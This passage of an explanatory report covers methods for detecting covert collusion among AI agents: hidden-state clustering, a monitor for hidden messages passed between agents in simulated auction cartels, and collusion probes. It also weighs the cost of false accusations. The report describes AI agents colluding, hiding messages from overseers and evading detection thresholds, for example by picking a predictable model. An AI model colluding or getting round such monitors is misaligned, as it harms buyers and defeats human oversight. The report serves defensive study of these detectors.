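2 × 0.41 × log₂(0.41 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.09 × log₂(0.09 / 0.25) = 0.32 bits.

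A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit of uncertainty, so learning one agent's choice removes about a third of the uncertainty about the other's.

The figure is the same whether the agents read the same review site or one copied the other. It would fall to zero for agents that merely read the site only if the investigator calculated it separately for days with and without the site's praise. Hidden states provide far more data than choices, but examining them does not remove this problem.

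### Splitting agents into groups

In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) use mutual information to search for groups of linked agents. They record each agent's hidden states many times, estimate the mutual information between every pair of agents, and build a graph with those values as link strengths. They then look for the division into two groups that has the weakest links between them.

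Suppose A and B share 0.30 bits, C and D share 0.30 bits, and every other pair shares 0.02. Simply cutting the fewest bits could split off a single agent that has weak links to everyone. The method therefore looks for a low normalised cut:

cut / (total links of group 1) + cut / (total links of group 2).

The cut is the information shared across the split, and a group's total adds up all the links of each of its members.

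| Split | Information across the split | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| A and B from C and D | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| A from the rest | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| A and C from B and D | 0.64 | 1.88 |

The first split is clearly the best. Twelve agents can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways, and each extra agent roughly doubles that number, so Berg and colleagues use a shortcut. They calculate the Fiedler vector, an eigenvector of a matrix built from the links, which gives each agent a positive or negative number. Agents with the same sign form a group, and repeating the process can find smaller groups within each group.

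The method will divide any set of agents in two, whether or not they form groups. Berg and colleagues therefore compare the average link within groups to the average link between them. The ratio is 15 in the example, and a ratio near 1 means the split is meaningless.

Berg and colleagues' most relevant test used agents that behaved alike without any link between them. They trained twelve small networks separately, each to imitate one of three fixed rules. Networks trained on the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time. Standard methods that sort agents by behaviour found three perfect groups, which would have been a false alarm for anyone looking for coordination. The researchers then gave each network its own random inputs and applied their method to the hidden states. The ratio was 1.01, and the split did not isolate any of the three groups.

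But the false groups reappeared when all the networks received the same inputs. Real agents usually share inputs. Lee's four pricing agents all read the same table of prices, so their hidden states would contain common information even if each agent was just pricing in its own interest.

The method's successes have the same weakness. In another test, twelve networks learned a game that rewarded agreement within three groups of four and within pairs inside each group. The method found every pair in all five runs and separated the groups cleanly in four. When two agents swapped groups halfway through, it identified the new groups even though the rewards had returned to normal. But these networks never exchanged messages. The method had detected a common cause, because members of a group received the same target as part of their input, and nothing else could have linked their hidden states once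 training was over.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information cannot distinguish interaction from a common input, and they suggest using the method to choose groups for closer study. An investigator could make the method more informative by giving each agent a random private detail, such as a small change in its cost, and checking whether that detail shows up in another agent's hidden states. If the agents are sellers, the check would have to account for what the other agent could infer about the first agent's cost from its public price.

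The method has barely been tested on language models. Berg and colleagues had one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read descriptions of how Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave worked together. They then treated the model's hidden states at the four names as four separate agents. The resulting grouping matched the described teams every time, which shows that the model represented the teams, but we can infer little from this about separate agents that each serve a different firm.

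### Blocking a suspicious message

Some experimental systems let agents pass hidden states directly to one another, which is faster than writing text but leaves nothing for a person to read. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for such messages and tested it in simulated auctions, where a cartel of bidders tried to keep the winning bid low. The monitor has three layers:

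1. The first measures how far a message differs from ordinary messages sent in the same situation.
2. The second reruns the decision with the message blocked, or uses another harmless comparison if no such run is available. If the receiver would bid 110 on average without the message but bids 102 with it, the message has lowered the bid by 8. The score also rises if the message changes the spread of likely bids.
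3. The third is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe ordinary messages using a small number of features. It gives a high score to messages that it describes badly or that contain rare features.

Each layer has a threshold that 95% of ordinary messages fall below, and a message has to exceed it before the next layer's evidence counts.

Kaur and colleagues report the monitor's accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random collusive case above a random innocent one. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used the same measure for Telegram channels. The monitor averaged 0.993 when sender and receiver ran the same model, so it would wrongly rank about 7 in 1,000 pairs of one collusive and one innocent case. When they ran different models, it scored 0.854, or about 146 wrong in 1,000. Different models need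 an extra step that translates one model's hidden states into a form the other can use.

An AUROC does not show how many innocent agents a monitor would flag at a given threshold. These scores also come from favourable conditions, because Kaur and colleagues instructed the cartel to suppress bids, designed its secret message in advance and told the receiver to interpret it. They counted bidders that colluded openly in text as positive cases too, so the scores measure detection of open collusion as well as hidden messages.

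In a separate test with 25 to 100 bidders, every positive case was a hidden message. The second layer scored a perfect 1.00 in all eight settings, while the first and third scored between 0.50 and 0.67. Almost all the useful evidence came from blocking the message and rerunning the decision, as in the experiments that remove a channel between agents.

This is also why the monitor can distinguish a link between agents from a shared model. If two copies would bid low anyway, blocking the message doesn't change their bids, and the second layer's score stays low. But the monitor can only test a channel that someone has recorded and can block. If the four sellers influenced one another only through their public prices, the monitor would have no messages to examine.

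### Training a detector on known colluders

Rose and colleagues look for signs of collusion in each agent's hidden states instead of its messages. They ran simulated committees of four agents, and in half of the runs they told some of the agents to collude and let them plan in private. From these runs they trained a probe, a simple formula that turns an agent's hidden states into a suspicion score. They then combined the group's scores in several ways, such as taking the highest or subtracting the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

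They tested the probes on four openly available models, using tasks that were not in the training data. In a card game where colluders concealed their signals, the best way of combining scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 for every model. Collusion was harder to detect in tasks such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a stock price. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest groups, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups in the model they examined. That figure is rough because the test included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of almost 3%.

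The honest and colluding groups ran the same model, so a shared model cannot explain why their scores differed. But the instruction to collude might explain it, since only the colluders received it. Rose and colleagues therefore also applied the probes to the pairs that had accepted each other's unchecked work without being told to collude. The best method's AUROC fell to 0.73, and three of the five methods did no better than guessing. Probes trained on agents told to collude may miss agents that drift into collusion, which is how the four sellers are more likely to collude.

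The published results for all three detectors come only from simulations with openly available models. In the real incidents Rein describes, the evidence came from reasoning and logs.

### Who could inspect rival firms' agents

Comparing hidden states requires access to several agents at once. Kaur and colleagues assume the defender is a platform that hosts the agents or passes messages between them. They note that such a platform might have full access to agents it hosts but could only change the prompts of agents that belong to others.

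This also limits what a platform can do about collusion. Telling cartel members to act independently moved the receivers' likely bids only 12% of the way back to normal. When Kaur and colleagues replaced the internal messages of three quarters of the cartel and told the rest to act independently, the bids moved 93% of the way back. The second result is so high partly because the replacement messages came from the same harmless runs that defined "normal".

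If the four sellers use openly available models, an investigator who has their complete inputs can rerun the models. Running the same version of a model on the same text reproduces its hidden states almost exactly, so nobody needs to have saved them. They would be a lot of data to store, since even Qwen3-0.6B produces about 28,700 numbers per token across its 28 layers.

Only the developer of a closed model, or a company that hosts it for the developer, can examine the model's internal states. If all four sellers rent the same model, one company may be able to examine all four agents, but it would be comparing confidential information from competing customers. A vendor's use of competitors' private data was central to the case against RealPage, so sellers would have good reason to insist that an independent auditor make the comparison. If the sellers use different vendors, no single company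 can examine all four agents.

Some of Rose and colleagues' methods could reduce the need to share data because they require only one suspicion score per agent. Each vendor could calculate the score for its own customer's agent and give it to an authority without revealing prompts or hidden states. But Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, so the authority would first have to put the vendors' scores on a common scale. It would also have to trust each vendor to report a result that could incriminate a customer.

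## What false accusations cost and where to set the threshold

The threshold determines which suspicion scores lead to accusations. A detector with excellent published accuracy can still be wrong about most of the groups it flags, so choosing a threshold requires estimating how many flags would be wrong and weighing the harm of false accusations against the harm of missed coordination.

### When coordination is rare

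Suppose an authority tests 1,000 groups of agents, of which 20 are coordinating, a base rate of 2%. If the test catches 90% of coordinating groups and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones, it flags 18 of the 20 coordinating groups and 49 of the 980 independent ones. Only 18 of the 67 flagged groups, or 27%, are coordinating.

Now suppose that each group consists of copies of one model, and that their shared habits raise the false positive rate to 30%. The test still catches 18 coordinating groups, but it also flags 294 independent ones, so it is right about only 6% of the groups it flags. In general,

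P(coordinating | flagged) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f),

where π is the base rate, s is the share of coordinating groups that the test flags, and f is the share of independent groups that it flags.

Nobody knows the base rate of covert coordination among AI agents. If it were 20%, a positive test result would be correct 82% of the time with the lower false positive rate and 43% with the higher one. An investigator who starts from a tip-off can reasonably assume a higher base rate than one who screens a whole marketplace.

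Shared habits can easily raise the false positive rate this much. Suppose a marketplace flags any group of twenty shopping agents in which at least eleven recommend the fitness watch. If each agent recommends the watch 25% of the time, the rule flags 0.4% of independent groups. It flags 25% of them if each agent recommends the watch 45% of the time, and 95% if each recommends it 70% of the time.

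### Politicians who looked like bots

Social scientists ran into the base-rate problem when they tried to count bots on Twitter. Many used Botometer, a program that scores accounts from 0 to 1 by how much they resemble a bot. *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tracked the scores of 4,134 accounts for three months. These included members of the German and American parliaments and openly labelled bots, so there was little doubt about which accounts were bots.

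One study assumed that 15% of Twitter accounts are bots and applied a bot-detection threshold of 0.76, taken from an earlier study. Of the accounts above the threshold, 41% belonged to people, and about 80% of the bots fell below it. These figures imply that the tool wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of people, but they made up a large share of the flagged accounts because people far outnumbered bots.

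When German politicians were used as the human sample, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 flagged politicians by hand. Only one showed anything like automation, because her Facebook posts also went out on Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive. About 7% of the politicians scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a researcher who tested every day and kept every positive result would have accused more of them than one who tested once.

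Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* reports that Botometer classified 7 of 68 Nobel laureates as bots, along with a third of 396 employees of the German news agency dpa. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found none. They looked only for automated accounts that malicious operators use to manipulate opinion, not for automated accounts in general. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser are less dismissive of Botometer. They note that a later version performs better, and recommend using it only as one step before people examine the accounts.

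### False links among many agents

Comparing agents in pairs creates many chances for error. Among 1,000 agents there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a test that wrongly links 0.1% of independent pairs produces about 500 false links. To keep the chance of any false link below 5%, the investigator would need an error rate of about one in ten million per pair. A permutation test with 2,000 shuffles, like the one that raised the false alarm about the wiki, cannot produce a p-value anywhere near that small.

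If those 500 false links fell at random, each agent would have about one, and a reviewer would see nothing resembling a group. But false links cluster among copies of the same model. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 agents run a model with such strong habits that the test links every pair of them. The test would then produce 1,225 false links among those 50 agents, and they would look like a large coordinated ring.

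Language models used as judges can make strongly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on roughly 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51.

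### Counting the same evidence twice

Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose three tests examine a group's wording, timing and prices, and each catches 90% of coordinating groups and wrongly flags 5% of independent ones. If the tests' errors were independent, three positive results would be 18 × 18 × 18 = 5,832 times as likely from a coordinating group as from an independent one. They would raise the probability of coordination from a base rate of 2% to 99%.

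But suppose all the agents run one model and all three tests respond to that model's habits. The tests then all flag the same 30% of independent groups. If they also all flag the same 90% of coordinating groups, three positive results are only 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 times as likely from a coordinating group as from an independent one. The probability of coordination is then 6%, the same as after one test.

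Researchers who study panels of AI judges have a formula for this loss. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With Kohli's nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding more such judges could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

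Better models can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In the main panel of ten smaller judges, a test that treated every vote as independent produced a significant result in 79% of samples for one type of question, compared with 52% for a test that allowed for shared errors.

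The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different developers helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, but its 21 judges were still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from one company. Mixing leading models with weaker ones helped more because the two groups shared few errors.

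Detectors that read hidden states can also count the same thing twice. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees in which some agents received a secret instruction to steer the vote, and others received the same instruction plus a note that they had decided to refuse. The researchers then rebuilt a published detector that flags agents whose hidden states differ from those of normal agents.

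| Agents | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Told to collude | 88% |
| Told to collude but refused | 85% |
| Coordinated for an honest reason | 76% |
| Received no special instruction | 19% |

The detector mostly responded to the presence of a private instruction. If 2% of agents were colluding and the rest were coordinating honestly, only 2.3% of the flagged agents would be colluders, so a flag would be almost no evidence of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a probe using the method of Rose and colleagues, and it did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers. Agreement between these two detectors would not be independent confirmation of collusion, because both would be responding to the same instruction.

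Evidence that a shared model or instruction could not produce, such as a payment record, is worth more than another measure of similarity.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a group is coordinating, given all the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an independent group, and C_FN the cost of leaving a coordinating group alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is therefore the better choice if

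p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a miss, it is 80%. Responses that do more damage to an innocent group therefore need higher thresholds. The ratios in the table are illustrative. The last column shows the highest false positive rate at which one positive test could justify the response by itself, assuming that 2% of groups are coordinating and the test catches 90% of them.

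| Response | Cost of a false accusation (a miss = 1) | Act if p exceeds | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1/30 | 3% | 55% |
| Request for logs | 1/5 | 17% | 9% |
| Suspension | 4 | 80% | 0.46% |
| Prosecution | 19 | 95% | 0.10% |

In the earlier example, a flagged group of copies had a 6% chance of coordinating, which is enough to justify monitoring. With the lower false positive rate, the chance was 27%, which would justify asking for logs. Neither figure is nearly high enough to justify suspension.

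It takes a lot of data to show that a test is accurate enough for the bottom two rows. As a rule of thumb, if a test flags none of n independent groups, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.46% would take about 650 independent groups with no false alarms, and 0.10% would take about 3,100. Rose and colleagues had only 36 honest runs in the test described earlier.

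The harm attributed to a missed case should include only what the response would have prevented. If a platform can ask for logs today and suspend the agents next week, waiting allows at most one more week of harm, so the threshold for immediate suspension should be higher. If a cartel overcharges thousands of tenants every month, the harm from waiting grows quickly. A wrongful suspension can also raise prices. Under the demand formula in Lee's market, removing one of four competing sellers raises the competitive price from 1.33 to 1.37.

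### Who pays for false accusations

Many false accusations would fall on sellers who use popular models. If 40% of sellers rent the same model, four sellers picked at random will all be using it 2.6% of the time. For a model with a 10% share, this happens only 0.01% of the time. Innocent groups of four sellers using the same model are therefore about 250 times as common for the more popular model, and most of the innocent groups flagged by a detector that reacts to similarity will be using that model.

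Small firms are especially exposed to false accusations. A large retailer can build a pricing system unlike anyone else's and pay economists to defend it. A small shop may have to rent a popular model, and may give up its agent rather than pay for a legal defence.

Wrong accusations can also cut people off from agents and accounts they rely on. In October 2026, during nationwide protests, Meta's automated security system took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump (Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta*, 2026). An AI tool running Claude had looked through profiles, posts and hashtags in sudden bursts. Instagram's engineers traced the suspension to this "reading" activity (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026). Organisers and attendees could not use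 the account for over an hour (Torff, *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, 2026), and Meta apologised.

Meta's system screened for bots, not for coordination between agents, and it correctly identified that software had made the requests. The error was treating automated reading as grounds for suspension. As more people use agents to read and post for them, signs of automation will become weaker evidence of wrongdoing. An hour offline usually does little harm, but it can matter a great deal during a protest, and restoring the account afterwards does not undo the harm.

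False accusations may also harm people who are never accused. A seller that fears an investigation may stop matching its rivals' price cuts, although matching is lawful and often saves buyers money. Agents may also have to give up legitimate cooperation, such as pooling their users' orders for a discount or warning one another about a fraudulent shop. The detector that flagged 76% of honest coordinators would block most cooperation of this kind.

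### Easterbrook and his critics

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook argued that wrongly condemning useful conduct is usually a worse error than wrongly tolerating harmful conduct. A monopoly's high profits attract new competitors, so the market tends to correct a court's mistake in tolerating it. No such force corrects a court that wrongly condemns a useful practice, because other courts follow the ruling and other firms abandon the practice. McChesney (2010), in *Easterbrook on Errors*, applies the argument to cartels. Each member can gain by undercutting the others, so a cartel that escapes punishment should eventually fall apart.

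*Easterbrook on False Positives* (Wright, 2007) quotes a calculation from a 2003 speech by Easterbrook. If ten courts independently judge the same harmless practice and each has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single nationwide order from that court could end the practice. Wright argues that the greatest harm does not appear in court records, because it consists of useful things that firms never try for fear of being sued.

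The ten judgments may not be independent. If all ten courts used the same similarity test, the chance of any wrongful condemnation might be only 10%, but if one court made that mistake, all ten would. Courts everywhere could then wrongly condemn the customers of a popular AI model at once.

Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, accepts the method of comparing the costs of errors but rejects the assumptions that bias it against enforcement. He disputes that new competitors reliably appear, that cartels are naturally unstable, and that bad rulings outlast market power. The road builders' cartel in Ticino lasted about six years, which supports him. Baker also notes that both kinds of error affect firms outside the case, since a wrongful conviction may discourage useful conduct and a wrongful acquittal may encourage harmful conduct. False convictions can even weaken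 deterrence, because a firm that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. If a detector flagged every user of a popular model, honest users would have little to gain from staying honest.

Lambert, another law professor, takes a middle position. He agrees that antitrust policy should minimise the combined cost of errors and decision-making, but doubts that false convictions are systematically worse than false acquittals. *The Easterbrook Theorem* starts from Easterbrook's ranking of the errors and treats the standard of proof in antitrust trials as a way to balance them. In the formula above, a higher C_FP pushes the threshold above 50%.

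McChesney's argument looks weak for some AI agents because it relies on sellers noticing that they can profit by undercutting, and the Gemini agents stuck at 3.00 in Lee's market never noticed. Easterbrook's point about lasting legal errors is stronger, particularly against a rule that treats using the same model as evidence of conspiracy, which could deter thousands of firms from using a good product. His point applies much less to a request for logs, which an authority can withdraw, and hardly at all to secret price signals, which serve no useful purpose.

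### Staged responses

The easiest safeguard is to let each result justify only the next check. In the earlier example, 20 of the 1,000 groups of copies are coordinating, and a similarity test wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The authority monitors the flagged groups and runs an experiment on them, such as forcing a price cut, that wrongly flags 2% of the independent groups tested. It then requests logs from the groups flagged by the experiment, and its review wrongly implicates 5% of the independent ones. Each check catches 90% of the coordinating groups that reach it.

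| After this check | Coordinating groups left | Independent groups left | Probability of coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity test | 18 | 294 | 6% |
| Experiment | 16.2 | 5.9 | 73% |
| Review of logs | 14.6 | 0.3 | 98% |

The probability now passes the threshold for suspension only after the last check. Being this cautious means missing five or six of the 20 coordinating groups. The calculation also assumes that the later checks do not make the same mistakes as the similarity test, so the experiment has to compare the agents with independent copies of the same model.

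In the meantime, a platform can choose measures that are easy to reverse. Slowing requests from the No Kings account, for example, would have dealt with the bursts of traffic without taking the account offline.

### Disclosure and appeal

People can correct an accusation only if they know about it. From August 2017 to December 2018, the public dashboard Hamilton 68 tracked about 600 Twitter accounts to follow Russian influence operations. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard 2017 2018*, which defends the project, an algorithm chose the accounts from networks that engaged with Russian propaganda. The team did not check every account individually and never published the list.

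Twitter identified the 644 accounts tracked by the Hamilton 68 dashboard and found that only 36 had registered in Russia, according to the Daily Dot. Yoel Roth, who later ran Twitter's trust and safety team, complained in an email that real people had been labelled Russian stooges "without evidence or recourse", The Washington Times (2023) reports.

The figure of 36 is not an error rate, because the dashboard's makers had said that many of the accounts were outside Russia and that some belonged to real users. They also kept the names secret to protect those users from harassment. But journalists and politicians often ignored these caveats, and nobody on a secret list could show that they did not belong there. An authority could avoid both problems by giving the evidence privately to the operators it suspects. To rerun the test, the operators would need to know the model version and prompts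 the investigator assumed, and how often the test flags independent copies. Disclosure also helps real colluders adapt, which is a good reason to prefer safe tests that still constrain a cartel even when the cartel knows how they work.

Appeals work badly if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the original detector. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people whose accounts Meta's AI had deleted by mistake often could appeal only to more AI. Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time, and their errors have the 0.56 correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured among leading models. When the first model is wrong, the second will also be wrong with probability 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60. An independent reviewer with the same accuracy would repeat the mistake only 8% of the time. Hossain and colleagues measured this correlation on comparisons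 of AI answers, so it may differ for account appeals, but the risk of repeated mistakes is a strong argument for having a person examine the evidence afresh and make the final decision.

A platform that handles appeals one at a time can also miss a common cause. A bug in Discord's safety systems wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*). If many successful appeals come from users of the same model, the platform should stop using the test on that model and review everyone it has flagged, including those who never appealed.

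### A separate threshold for each model

An investigator can treat users of different models equally by setting a separate threshold for each model, based on how independent copies of it behave. For example, the marketplace could set each model's threshold so that it flags 1% of independent groups of twenty shopping agents.

| Probability that one agent picks the watch | Flag the group if at least this many pick it |
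|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11 |
| 0.45 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 19 |

Fifteen matching recommendations would be enough to flag a group that runs either of the first two models, but not the third. The marketplace would have to measure these probabilities again whenever the developer updates the model or the shop changes its page. Mohsin and Rahman found that even unfamiliar phrasing in the agents' prompts could stop a threshold from keeping to the false positive rate they had set it for. Their remedy was to set the threshold using phrasing that the detector had not seen in training.

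Separate thresholds also give colluders a way to avoid detection. An operator who secretly controls fifteen of twenty agents could choose the third model and stay below its limit of nineteen. Lowering that limit to fifteen would catch the operator but also flag 42% of the independent groups running the same model. For a model this predictable, the investigator needs evidence other than agreement.
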